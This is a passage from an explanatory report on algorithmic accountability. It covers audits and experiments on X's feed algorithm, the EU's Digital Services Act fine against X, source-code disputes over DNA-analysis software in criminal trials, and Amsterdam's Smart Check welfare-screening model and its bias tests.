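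The audit did raise questions that nobody could have raised by watching the feed. One of Grok's labels records whether a post leans left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. However, the code can also count how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each viewer receives and log the totals with the viewer's user ID. This logging is off by default, and it is unknown whether X has turned it on. If it has, the company holds a record of the political content that identifiable people see, and services outside the release might use it.

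#### Code that no longer runs

X's engineers rebuilt "For you" in 2025 but left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository, though nothing in the new product calls them. The pipelines' files refer to 36 settings that the release no longer defines. These settings look exactly like dead-ends, and Bekavac and Mayer say they would have reported findings about defunct mechanisms if they had not checked whether the code was reachable.

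For example, the release contains a rule that helps verified users' posts reach strangers. Posts by other users had to be liked by someone in the stranger's network, or their author followed by someone in it, but verified users were exempt. The exemption was on by default in July 2023, but the 2025 feed does not run that code. The first release also multiplied paying users' scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. Those multipliers are not in the current version.

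Paying users may still get more reach, though less visibly. The checkmark is an input to Navi, and an older recommendation service places posts by paying users ahead of all others by default. The released code for push notifications still calls that service.

Bekavac and Mayer limit their claims to the released code because they could not observe which parts X runs, and outsiders cannot confirm that the published code matches the code on X's servers. X published a separate, rewritten repository in January 2026, which they did not analyse because they had already begun and X's help pages still referred to the older one. Their 13 dead-ends therefore apply to the September 2025 release, and someone would have to repeat the walk to find out which remain.

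They ask X to publish its working settings, mark which code is live and update the release whenever the real system changes. Even then, an auditor with Grok and its prompts would need X's stored labels to reconstruct a past decision. The software stores one set of labels for each post, but a language model can give a different answer when run again on the same post.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

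*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) investigated how the feed affects its readers, which the published code and the audit do not show. The researchers did this without seeing internal data or asking X for help. Because X lets users choose between its two feeds, they could pay people to use one or the other.

The researchers recruited active X users in the United States through the polling company YouGov in July 2023. After participants answered a survey, the researchers randomly assigned each one to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed a second survey. Of these, 3,759 (76%) had been using the algorithmic feed before the study and 1,206 (24%) the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm off in the first group and on in the second.

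About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The main analysis compares people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it, because those who complied may differ from those who did not. This preserves the benefit of randomisation but usually understates the effect on people who actually switch to the assigned feed.

#### Effects on political attitudes

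Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm differed from those who stayed in several ways. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show the effects that are reasonably compatible with the data:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime (0.7 to 8.7).
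- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2).
- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (1.8 to 13.0).

The researchers also combined related questions into indexes and measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
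|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 |
| All questions on policy and current news | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

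These effects are modest. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Several intervals begin close to zero, so the experiment is better evidence that the algorithm shifted opinions to the right than of how far it shifted them. The combined index is the most convincing result, because researchers who test many questions separately will find some effects by chance.

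The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these loyalties may be too rigid to change in seven weeks, whereas opinions about current events are more flexible.

Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects. A small sample cannot explain this, because this group was three times as large as the other group.

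#### Why switching off did not undo the effect

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 1.0 point more common. Posts by political activists were 5.9 points more common, while posts by news organisations were 15.5 points less common, a drop of more than half.

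People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow more of the conservative activists it showed them. This affects their chronological feed too, since it consists of posts from accounts they follow. At the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 9.0 points more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched (2.6 to 15.5). Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore still follows many of the accounts it introduced.

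This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. The researchers compared two groups who had chosen different feeds before the study, rather than switching the feed on and then off again for the same people. Those groups may also differ in how easily a feed can influence them. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but personality could still account for some of it. The feed recordings at the end of the study also came from only 599 people.

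The explanation affects how to interpret an earlier study, in which Guess and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. People used the platforms less and saw different political content, but their attitudes did not detectably change. This does not show that feed algorithms have no political effects because, as Gauthier and colleagues point out, the study only switched algorithms off, and doing so on X had no effect either. The two studies therefore agree where they can be compared. Neither shows how Facebook's algorithm had affected users before 2020, since the X experiment studied a platform with a different owner and different content.

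#### From the effect back to the code

The experiment tested the whole algorithm at once, so it cannot identify which line of code, model or weight was responsible. The boost for paying users could have favoured conservatives if more of them paid. The ranking model could have learned that posts by conservative activists attract more replies. Or the effect could have come from the sources that supply posts by strangers. Each cause would call for a different remedy. Musk's ownership is unlikely to fully explain the effect, because Twitter's own researchers had reported in a 2022 paper that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries.

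The code audit can't fill this gap because the two studies examined different systems. The experiment ended in September 2023, and the audited code dates from September 2025, after X had rebuilt the feed. X can also change its algorithm at any time, including during a study, without telling researchers. The experiment is good evidence about active American users in the summer of 2023, but it doesn't show how today's feed behaves or how the feed affects people who rarely open X.

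### The audit that X commissions

The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes special duties on online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and X has been subject to them since August 2023. These platforms must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to elections and public debate that arise from the design of their recommendation algorithms. Article 37 also requires them to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year.

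X hired the accounting firm BDO for the audit of August 2024 to June 2025. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives an overall opinion of "Negative", which sounds like a severe verdict. In fact, BDO did not find X in breach of any of the 75 requirements it considered:

| BDO's conclusion | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Positive, or positive with comments | 51 |
| No relevant event in the period, so BDO examined only the design of X's procedures | 14 |
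| No opinion, because the European Commission was investigating | 10 |

BDO says the overall opinion was negative only because it gave no opinion on the ten requirements, and would otherwise have been "Positive with comments". It argues that it had too little information about the Commission's reasons for opening proceedings to design suitable tests.

The ten included the most important questions about the feed, whether X had properly assessed its systemic risks and whether it had reduced them. They also included the rules on deceptive design, advertising records and researchers' access to public data, which the Commission soon found X had broken. The 51 favourable conclusions include duties as simple as giving authorities a contact address, so readers can learn little about the platform from a count that gives every duty equal weight.

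BDO's favourable conclusions also cover Article 27, which requires platforms to give users a general, plain-language explanation of the main parameters of their recommendation systems. X could satisfy BDO on this requirement while outsiders had no way to learn the weights that determine the ranking. BDO did not test whether anyone could predict or reproduce the feed.

BDO also says that only X, the Commission and the responsible national regulator should rely on the report, and that it accepts no responsibility to anyone except X. The law nevertheless requires X to publish the report.

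KPMG (2026), itself an audit firm, compared the audits of different platforms. The share of positive opinions rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Platforms may have improved their compliance, but these percentages don't measure it directly. As X's case shows, an auditor can issue a negative opinion without finding a fault. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned early on in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional audit firms might crowd out more ambitious methods with standardised procedures and tight timetables. BDO worked to a general international standard for assurance engagements, which fits their prediction, although one audit cannot confirm it.

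### Data for researchers

Article 40 of the Act lets independent researchers study a platform without relying on its auditor. Platforms must let eligible researchers use public data, such as posts and their like counts. Researchers who want internal data can apply to a national regulator, which vets them and sends the request to the platform. Regulators can also order a platform to explain the design and logic of its recommendation system.

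These powers could fill many of the gaps in X's published code. Bekavac and Mayer list their dead ends as things to request, including the working weights, the definitions of Grok's labels and the scores of matched posts with and without a checkmark. The Act neither names source code nor excludes it. According to BDO, however, the provisions on internal data and on explanations to regulators were among the 14 that were not triggered between August 2024 and June 2025.

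Researchers did try to use the right to public data, and X's handling of their requests became one of the reasons for the fine.

### The fine of 120 million euros

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, its first penalty under the Digital Services Act. Its *Commission Decision* (2025) found three breaches, using evidence from a wide range of sources. The full decision became public when a committee of the US House of Representatives released it.

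Twitter used to give blue checkmarks to well-known accounts after confirming who ran them. X sells the same symbol to subscribers without requiring proof of identity, and still calls their accounts "verified". The European Commission considered this deceptive. It relied on a 2023 survey by Xiao and colleagues in which more than half of respondents wrongly believed that a checkmark still required proof of identity. It also interviewed a former employee about a warning of such confusion in an internal document from before the launch. X acknowledged in its risk assessment that some users might make this mistake, but told the Commission that it had never tested how people understood the symbol.

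**The advertising repository.** Large platforms must keep a public, searchable record of the advertisements they show. Paul Bouchaud, a French researcher, searched X's repository for samples drawn from a collection of 31,362 advertisements that X had shown to 151 users in France. The repository contained only 58% of a random sample of 250, and 52% of another sample from some of the largest advertisers. The Commission's staff also tested the search tool. It made users wait 200 seconds for a report, but when the staff bypassed this delay, they received accurate reports in 15 seconds. X had claimed that its technical architecture prevented faster answers.

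**Access for researchers.** X interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly, put unnecessary obstacles in the application process and gave researchers too little data. It also prohibited them from collecting public posts automatically. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, these practices undermined research into several systemic risks.

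No part of the fine was for how X ranks posts in "For you", but the Commission did discuss the ranking of replies in its case against the checkmark. X places subscribers' replies higher under other people's posts, and higher still for more expensive subscriptions, without telling readers that the position is paid for. The Commission argued that this made the checkmark more deceptive, because readers would assume that a prominent reply was ranked on merit. It could establish the practice without source code because X advertised it to subscribers on a help page. France's campaign finance authority had already barred political candidates from using the boost in the six months before an election because it considered the boost undisclosed advertising.

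The commissioned audits played a small but useful part in the European Commission's case against X. The audit report for 2024 criticised X's advertising search tool as too difficult for an average user, and the auditors could not get an automated connection to the repository to work. The Commission cited both findings against X. An auditor paid by the platform can therefore supply evidence for a penalty if it tests something specific and a regulator reads the result. A year later, BDO expressed no opinion on the same requirements because the regulator had taken them up.

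The decision also addresses the problem of many hands. The Commission held that X's Irish subsidiary, two parent companies and Musk personally were together "the provider of X", so none of them could easily pass responsibility to another.

### What X has had to change

X had 60 working days to tell the Commission how it would deal with the checkmark, and 90 to deal with the advertising repository and researchers' access. On 16 February 2026 the companies and Musk filed three court cases against the decision, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. In a statement that Bitdefender quotes, X complained of an "incomplete and superficial investigation" and of violations of its right to defend itself.

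While the case continued, X agreed to some changes. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 16 July, lists better search and faster answers in the advertising repository, an automated connection to it, and more information about each advertisement. Eligible researchers are to get public data free and through a quicker application process, and X will no longer forbid them to collect it automatically. X has six months, until January 2027, to carry out the plan.

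X must then submit an external audit of the changes and carry out any recommendations. The European Board for Digital Services, which consists of national regulators, had told the Commission in June that the proposed audit measures and the plan as a whole were insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

The dispute has since become diplomatic. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's case before the EU's General Court, and that the Commission replied it was ready to defend the fine. The court could still annul the decision.

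So far, the Commission is the only examiner X has had to answer to. It could demand documents, reject X's explanations and impose a fine, the powers that Bovens's definition of accountability calls for. But it depended on outsiders for much of its evidence, and a survey of users and a sample of French advertisements were more useful to it than 615,000 lines of code.

The code audit and the experiment both appeared after the fine, and the experiment concerned Americans, whom European law does not protect, so it would be unfair to say that they failed. They also investigated a harder question than whether an advertisement is missing from a public record, which a regulator can show by searching for it. To penalise a platform for the political effects of its ranking, a regulator would have to establish what the ranking does, why this amounts to a systemic risk in Europe and what the company should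 have done about it. The December decision did not rule on X's duties to assess and reduce such risks.

The Commission has since brought a similar case against TikTok. In November 2026 it issued preliminary findings that the company had failed to stop its algorithm from drawing users into long runs of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommendation system of a major social media platform, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. Part of the evidence came from TikTok's own risk assessments, which had identified some of the problems. The Commission says TikTok then neither analysed them properly nor introduced adequate safeguards. TikTok can contest the findings before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine of up to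 6% of the company's annual worldwide revenue.

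## DNA-analysis software in criminal trials: what access to source code revealed

X decided which parts of its code to publish, and outsiders could not obtain the rest. In American criminal trials, judges have ordered the owners of DNA-analysis software to show their code to defence experts. One of those experts found a function in New York City's software that the city's laboratory had never disclosed.

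### How the software weighs a DNA sample

A crime laboratory compares DNA at a fixed set of positions, called loci. At each locus a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent. If a sample comes from one person, an analyst can check whether the suspect has the same alleles. A sample from a gun that three people have handled is much harder to analyse. Their alleles overlap, some fail to appear because there is too little DNA ("drop-out"), and stray DNA can add others ("drop-in"). Often nobody can be sure how many people contributed.

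Probabilistic genotyping software uses statistical models of these problems to compare two explanations of a sample. It reports a likelihood ratio:

LR = (probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed) / (probability of the same data if an unknown, unrelated person contributed instead)

Suppose a swab from a stolen phone contains DNA from its owner and one other person, and the laboratory examines three loci. The numbers in this example are invented.

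- **First locus.** The swab shows alleles 10, 12, 14 and 15. The owner has 10 and 12, and the suspect has 14 and 15. If the suspect touched the phone, the test should show exactly these four, so the probability is about 1. An unknown person would have to have 14 and 15 too. If 10% of the alleles in the population are 14 and 20% are 15, the chance of that is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04, because there are two ways to inherit the pair. The ratio is 1 / 0.04 = 25.
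- **Second locus.** The same reasoning gives a ratio of 10.
- **Third locus.** The swab shows 8, 9 and 11. The owner has 8 and 9, and the suspect has two copies of 8. If the suspect was the other contributor, 11 must be stray DNA, which has a probability of 5%. About 25% of people have a pair of alleles that would explain the result. The ratio is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, which favours the suspect.

The software multiplies the three numbers to get 50 (25 × 10 × 0.2). Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* that New York's laboratory also translated ratios into words. It described a ratio between 10 and 100 as "moderate" support for the prosecution's explanation, 100 to 1,000 as "strong", and anything higher as "very strong".

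### The Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner runs the city's crime laboratory. Its staff developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) and began using it on criminal cases in April 2011. They applied it to about 1,350 cases, some from other jurisdictions, over the next five and a half years. A state subcommittee of DNA experts had unanimously recommended FST in 2010 without access to its source code. The laboratory's own validation study covered 439 mixtures, each containing DNA from two or three known people. When defence lawyers asked to see the code, the laboratory refused, saying it was proprietary.

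That changed with the federal prosecution of Kevin Johnson. Police had found two guns in the flat of an ex-girlfriend with whom he sometimes stayed. FST gave a likelihood ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, made a common mistake when it described the first result as meaning that the gun was 156 times more likely than not to carry Johnson's DNA. The ratio means that the data were 156 times more probable if Johnson had contributed DNA than if a stranger had. If 1,000 people were equally likely to have handled the gun, a ratio of 156 would raise the probability that Johnson did so from 0.1% to only about 14%.

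In July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ruled that the source code was relevant, at least to a hearing on whether the expert evidence was admissible, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. She was the first judge to make the laboratory hand over the code, but a protective order barred the defence from sharing or discussing it.

The defence gave the code to Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist and engineer at a private forensics firm. He concluded that "the correctness of the behavior of the FST software should be seriously questioned". Among other problems, the defence experts found a function named CheckFrequencyForRemoval. At each locus, it added up the frequencies of the observed alleles in each of four ethnic groups. If the total reached 97% in any group, FST ignored the locus without telling the user. This rule contradicted the method that the laboratory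 had set out in publications and sworn testimony. *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (Buckleton and Curran, 2020) describes the same rule.

The rule seems to have been a hasty fix. Soon after the launch in 2011, the laboratory's staff noticed a mathematical problem that could skew results. They took FST offline, rewrote parts of it and resumed casework by July, after a "performance check" but no new validation study. They did not tell the state commission that oversees forensic methods. Eugene Lien, a technical leader at the laboratory, described these events in a 2017 affidavit and argued that the commission did not need to know because the method had not changed. If the laboratory had published a cryptographic commitment to the approved program, as Kroll and colleagues recommend for other public decisions, anyone checking the running version against that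 commitment would have noticed the change.

Johnson pleaded guilty and received 28 months in prison, so no jury considered Adams's criticisms. The public could read them only in heavily redacted form. The laboratory had refused ProPublica's public-records request for the code, citing computer security. In September 2017 ProPublica asked Caproni to lift her order, with help from a legal clinic at Yale. The laboratory did not oppose the request, and she granted it in October. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, the laboratory still defended FST and regarded Adams's criticisms as cosmetic.

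### What the undisclosed rule did to the results

Suppose alleles 8, 9 and 11 make up 97% of the alleles at the third locus in the phone example. FST would then drop the only locus that favours the suspect, and the likelihood ratio would rise from 50 to 250, or from "moderate" to "strong" support. At another locus, the rule could instead remove evidence against the suspect.

After ProPublica published the code, Matthews and colleagues, including Adams, measured the effect by running FST with the function on and off. The function removed data from 104 of the laboratory's 439 validation mixtures, or 24%. Nobody could run this kind of test with the feed code that X released.

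They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, making 28,000 comparisons. The figures give only limited support to Matthews and colleagues' conclusion that the rule skewed results towards implicating innocent people. FST wrongly favoured the prosecution in 23 comparisons with the rule on and 23 with it off, though not always for the same people. The rule did make some of these errors look more serious, raising the number with at least "moderate" support from 5 to 9.

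*Examination of Aspects of the Probabilistic Genotyping Tool* describes a test of a near copy of FST on simulated three-person mixtures. On average, ignoring a locus favoured the defendant if the sample showed six alleles there, and the prosecution if it showed five. People with common alleles were more likely to be worse off.

The effect on most cases was therefore probably small. But a defendant could not tell whether FST had discarded evidence in his case, and the laboratory was defending its results with a validation study done before it changed the program.

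### Why the defence found what reviewers had missed

The state's experts could presumably have understood the code, but unlike Johnson's lawyers, they had no client who might go to prison because of a mistake in it. The lawyers were the kind of critical audience that Kemper and Kolkman consider necessary for accountability. They also had a specialist who knew what to look for, and the judge could compel the laboratory to cooperate.

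A judge can also exclude evidence, which gives a laboratory a reason to answer questions. Mark Dwyer, a state judge, excluded FST results from two cases in 2014 and two more in October 2017. He doubted that scientists accepted the program, especially as New York had stopped using it and no other laboratory had adopted it. His first two rulings came before any outsider had read the code, so a court could reject FST without it. Almost every other judge admitted the results.

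This form of oversight was also slow. The first outside review came more than five years after FST's first cases, and a few months later the laboratory replaced FST with STRmix, a commercial program. The laboratory said it switched because of new FBI standards, not because of any fault in FST. A coalition of defence lawyers asked the state's inspector general to review the earlier cases. In many of them, the defendant had never had an expert to examine the software.

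### TrueAllele and the case for secrecy

Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company, sells a rival program called TrueAllele. New Jersey prosecutors used it against Corey Pickett, whom police arrested after a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017. Conventional analysis had already linked his DNA to a ski mask found along his escape route. The DNA on a revolver was unsuitable for conventional analysis, but TrueAllele identified him as a contributor.

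At the time, New Jersey prosecutors had to show that scientists in the relevant field generally accepted a new method before a judge could admit it in a criminal trial. Pickett's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code so that Adams could examine it before they cross-examined Mark Perlin, co-founder of Cybergenetics. The company offered to let Adams inspect the code under video surveillance on a computer it provided. He could take only handwritten notes, and a breach would carry an automatic penalty of $1 million. The company later dropped a demand that Adams hand over his notes. Adams objected that he could not run the code or properly consult other specialists. The trial judge sided with the prosecution.

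In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision. It held that defendants can obtain the code of new probabilistic genotyping software, along with its design documents, bug reports and records of changes, if they show a particular need. A trial judge must consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's secrets and anything else relevant to the case. The ruling gave Pickett access under a protective order but did not find TrueAllele unreliable.

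Perlin had argued that the code was a trade secret in a market with at least ten competing groups. He also thought that reading it would be futile, estimating that one person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to get through its 170,000 lines. Cybergenetics had published its method and let defence teams test the program online. In another court filing, the company cited more than 35 validation studies, none of which had used the source code.

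There is a serious argument for relying on testing rather than code review. A court mainly needs to know how often a program implicates the wrong person, and tests on samples from known people measure that directly. Stephanie Davis Elson, an assistant prosecutor, asked the court to reconsider, arguing that testing, not code review, had uncovered the problems in FST and its competitor STRmix. She was partly right about FST. The laboratory's staff found the original mathematical problem, but the defence found the undisclosed repair by reading the code. Briefs in the Pickett case also blamed coding errors in STRmix for misleading results, and STRmix (2021) replied that some of the statements about its software were incorrect.

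Testing has two weaknesses that access to the code can help with. First, it covers only the software version and samples tested. Upturn, a non-profit that submitted a brief, pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's evidence was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. Second, tests cannot easily show that a likelihood ratio is the right size. A laboratory knows whether a person contributed to a test mixture, but as Matthews and colleagues note, there is no known correct ratio to compare with the program's answer. If FST reports 156 for a true contributor, the result correctly favors that person being a contributor, but the test cannot show whether the ratio should have been 15. To judge that, an expert has to examine the model and how the programmers implemented it.

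The court overstated what happened in New York. It wrote that code review had shown FST to be unreliable and that the city had to eliminate it, but the laboratory gave a different reason for dropping it, and later tests found modest effects. The court's main point still holds, because neither side could know in advance what a review of TrueAllele would find.

The terms of access determine how much an expert can learn. Defence teams in two cases at first had to read TrueAllele's code on a read-only iPad, taking notes with pen and paper, according to The Next Web (2021). The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reports that they later won an electronic copy they could run and test.

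### How a laboratory can pass without testing what it needs to know

DNA-analysis software can mislead a jury even when its code correctly implements its assumptions. Most programs of this kind assume that the contributors to a DNA sample are unrelated. Mayer Herskovic, a Hasidic Jew from Brooklyn, received a four-year sentence for gang assault after FST linked him to DNA on the victim's shoe. His lawyer planned to argue on appeal that the laboratory had never tested FST on such a close-knit community, whose members probably share many ancestors and therefore much of their DNA.

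Laboratories are supposed to catch such problems through internal validation, the tests they run before using a program on real cases. A US standard called ASB 018, which the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' standards board published in 2020, sets out what these tests must include. In 2023 a federal judge counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting a program's results.

Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined whether compliance with ASB 018 deserves that weight. They listed everything the standard says a laboratory "shall" do and read each requirement as leniently as its wording allowed. They then searched five public STRmix validation reports from four laboratories for passages that could satisfy each requirement. Finally, they compared the reports with the aims stated in the standard and its factsheet.

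All five reports could count as compliant. Three were older than the standard, so those laboratories could have met it without changing anything.

| Aim of the standard | Wording that lets a laboratory do less | What the reports contain |
|---|---|---|
| Test the software together with the analyst who uses it | "Consider" the effect of misjudging the number of contributors | Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number in their main accuracy tests |
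| Test the kinds of sample the laboratory meets | Include samples that represent casework, with no duty to say what casework involves | Only Colorado and Maryland deliberately tested mixtures that included relatives |
| Compare results with criteria set in advance | "Address" accuracy and error rates | Maryland found up to 1.3% false positives and 16% false negatives, and called the performance "as expected" |
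| Set limits on the software's use | Evaluate "potential limitations", with no duty to state any | No laboratory used the failures it saw to rule out a type of sample |

An analyst has to estimate the number of contributors to a DNA mixture before running STRmix, and the estimate can greatly affect the result. In New York's 2021 report, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software then missed some true contributors. A laboratory can satisfy one requirement by measuring error rates with the correct number, and another by changing the number for a few samples and noting whether the likelihood ratio goes up or down. It can therefore meet both requirements without measuring how often its analysts and the software together get the answer wrong.

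Some laboratories may not have done the testing themselves. According to the memo that opens Colorado's report, ESR, the developer of STRmix, submitted the summary and data. If a court accepts such a report as independent assurance, the standard enables audit-washing, the use of a weak audit to lend credibility to a system.

Jin and colleagues show what the wording of ASB 018 permits. They do not show how strictly accreditation bodies apply it, or that STRmix has given wrong results in real cases. Because 91 US laboratories use STRmix, they expect roughly 100 validation reports to exist, but the voluntary public repository held five. Team members Adams and Dan Krane, a DNA specialist, often testify in cases that involve such software, which gives them a professional interest in the question. Readers can check their claims against the published reports.

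Federal courts in California in 2024 and New York in 2025 excluded software results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated. A defence lawyer can make that argument only if the laboratory has stated a range, and ASB 018 does not require laboratories to state one.

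## Amsterdam's welfare screening model: good documents and a failed pilot

In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, requested documents, code and data on Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam was developing to screen applications for welfare benefits. The city complied immediately, although other authorities had resisted such requests for more than a year.

The city was keen to show it had learned from earlier scandals. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm, and resigned over the affair in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that city officials began designing Smart Check in 2019, consulted outside experts and tested the model for bias. They wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger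 share of those they investigated, and they projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

### How Smart Check scored an application

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each new welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. Investigations can delay money the applicant urgently needs, and more than half find no wrongdoing. The city intended Smart Check to select whom to investigate, instead of caseworkers.

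The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age. They also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity.

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine". In its basic form, this type of model learns a separate contribution for each fact and adds them up, so a reader can see what raised a score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every applicant starts at −0.2. Some savings add 0.3, three registered addresses add 0.4, and a clean record subtracts 0.1. The total is 0.4, which a standard formula turns into a score between 0 and 1:

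1 / (1 + e^−0.4) = 0.60

Smart Check flagged scores above 0.56, so this applicant would face an investigation. If the extra addresses added nothing, the total would be 0 and the score 0.50, so the application would go through as normal. This explanation could help an applicant contest a flag, but it would not show whether having several addresses is a fair reason for suspicion.

The contributions came from 3,400 past investigations, which were a poor guide to new applicants for two reasons. First, they covered only people who had already been selected for investigation. More than half of these files were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare population. Second, the labels recorded the judgement of city staff, which the city admitted was open to interpretation. If staff had been wrong more often about one ethnic group, the model could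 reproduce their mistakes.

### Which mistakes to share out equally

Before testing for bias, the city had to decide what equal treatment meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
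| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures but better on the fourth, because a flag against them was less likely to be a mistake.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share. Its officials reasoned that the harm to people comes from needless investigations, so every group should bear the same burden of them. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too narrowly on efficiency.

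The city's measure can be satisfied even when applicants with nothing to investigate face a higher risk of being flagged in one group than in the other. The figures above imply that about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data had nothing to investigate, compared with 53% of the Dutch ones. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of everyone in each group, the measure would be satisfied. But because the wrongful flags would fall on a smaller share of the non-Dutch group, non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would face a 35% risk of being flagged, against 26% for their Dutch counterparts.

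For the first bias test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

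Unusually, the city measured its caseworkers in the same way. They had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the old files

The team tried to remove the nationality bias by reweighting the training data, which means making some old files count more than others. A common version of the method has four steps, shown here with 1,000 invented files, half of them from each group:

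1. Sort the files by nationality and outcome. Suppose investigators found a problem in 300 of the 500 non-Western files and 200 of the 500 Western ones.
2. Work out how many files each category would hold if nationality and outcome were unrelated. Half of all the files had a problem, so each category would hold 250.
3. Divide the expected number by the actual number to get a weight for each category.
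4. Train the model again, counting each mistake in proportion to the weight of the file.

| Category | Actual files | Weight | Files after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, problem found | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, problem found | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, no problem | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |

In the weighted files, non-Western applicants are no more likely than others to have a problem. So if a fact about an applicant used to raise the score mainly because it was common among non-Western applicants, it now has much less influence. The model still never receives anyone's nationality, although the people training it need that information.

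Amsterdam's weights went in these directions, and they made the false positive share, the measure the city had chosen, almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

Other gaps remained or grew. The city did not try to correct the bias against men, which stayed about the same. Parents caring for children full-time had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew. So did the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. An imperfect model cannot equalise all the main error rates for groups that differ in how often they make errors, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the problem when it calls this kind of trade-off mathematically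 guaranteed.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised the related objection that equal treatment of migrants overall does not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular neighbourhood. An auditor can check some of these combinations, but the groups soon become too small to measure.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Staff still reviewed the cases it flagged, but this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

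The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. Its flags were about as likely as theirs to uncover a problem. The direction of the bias had also changed:

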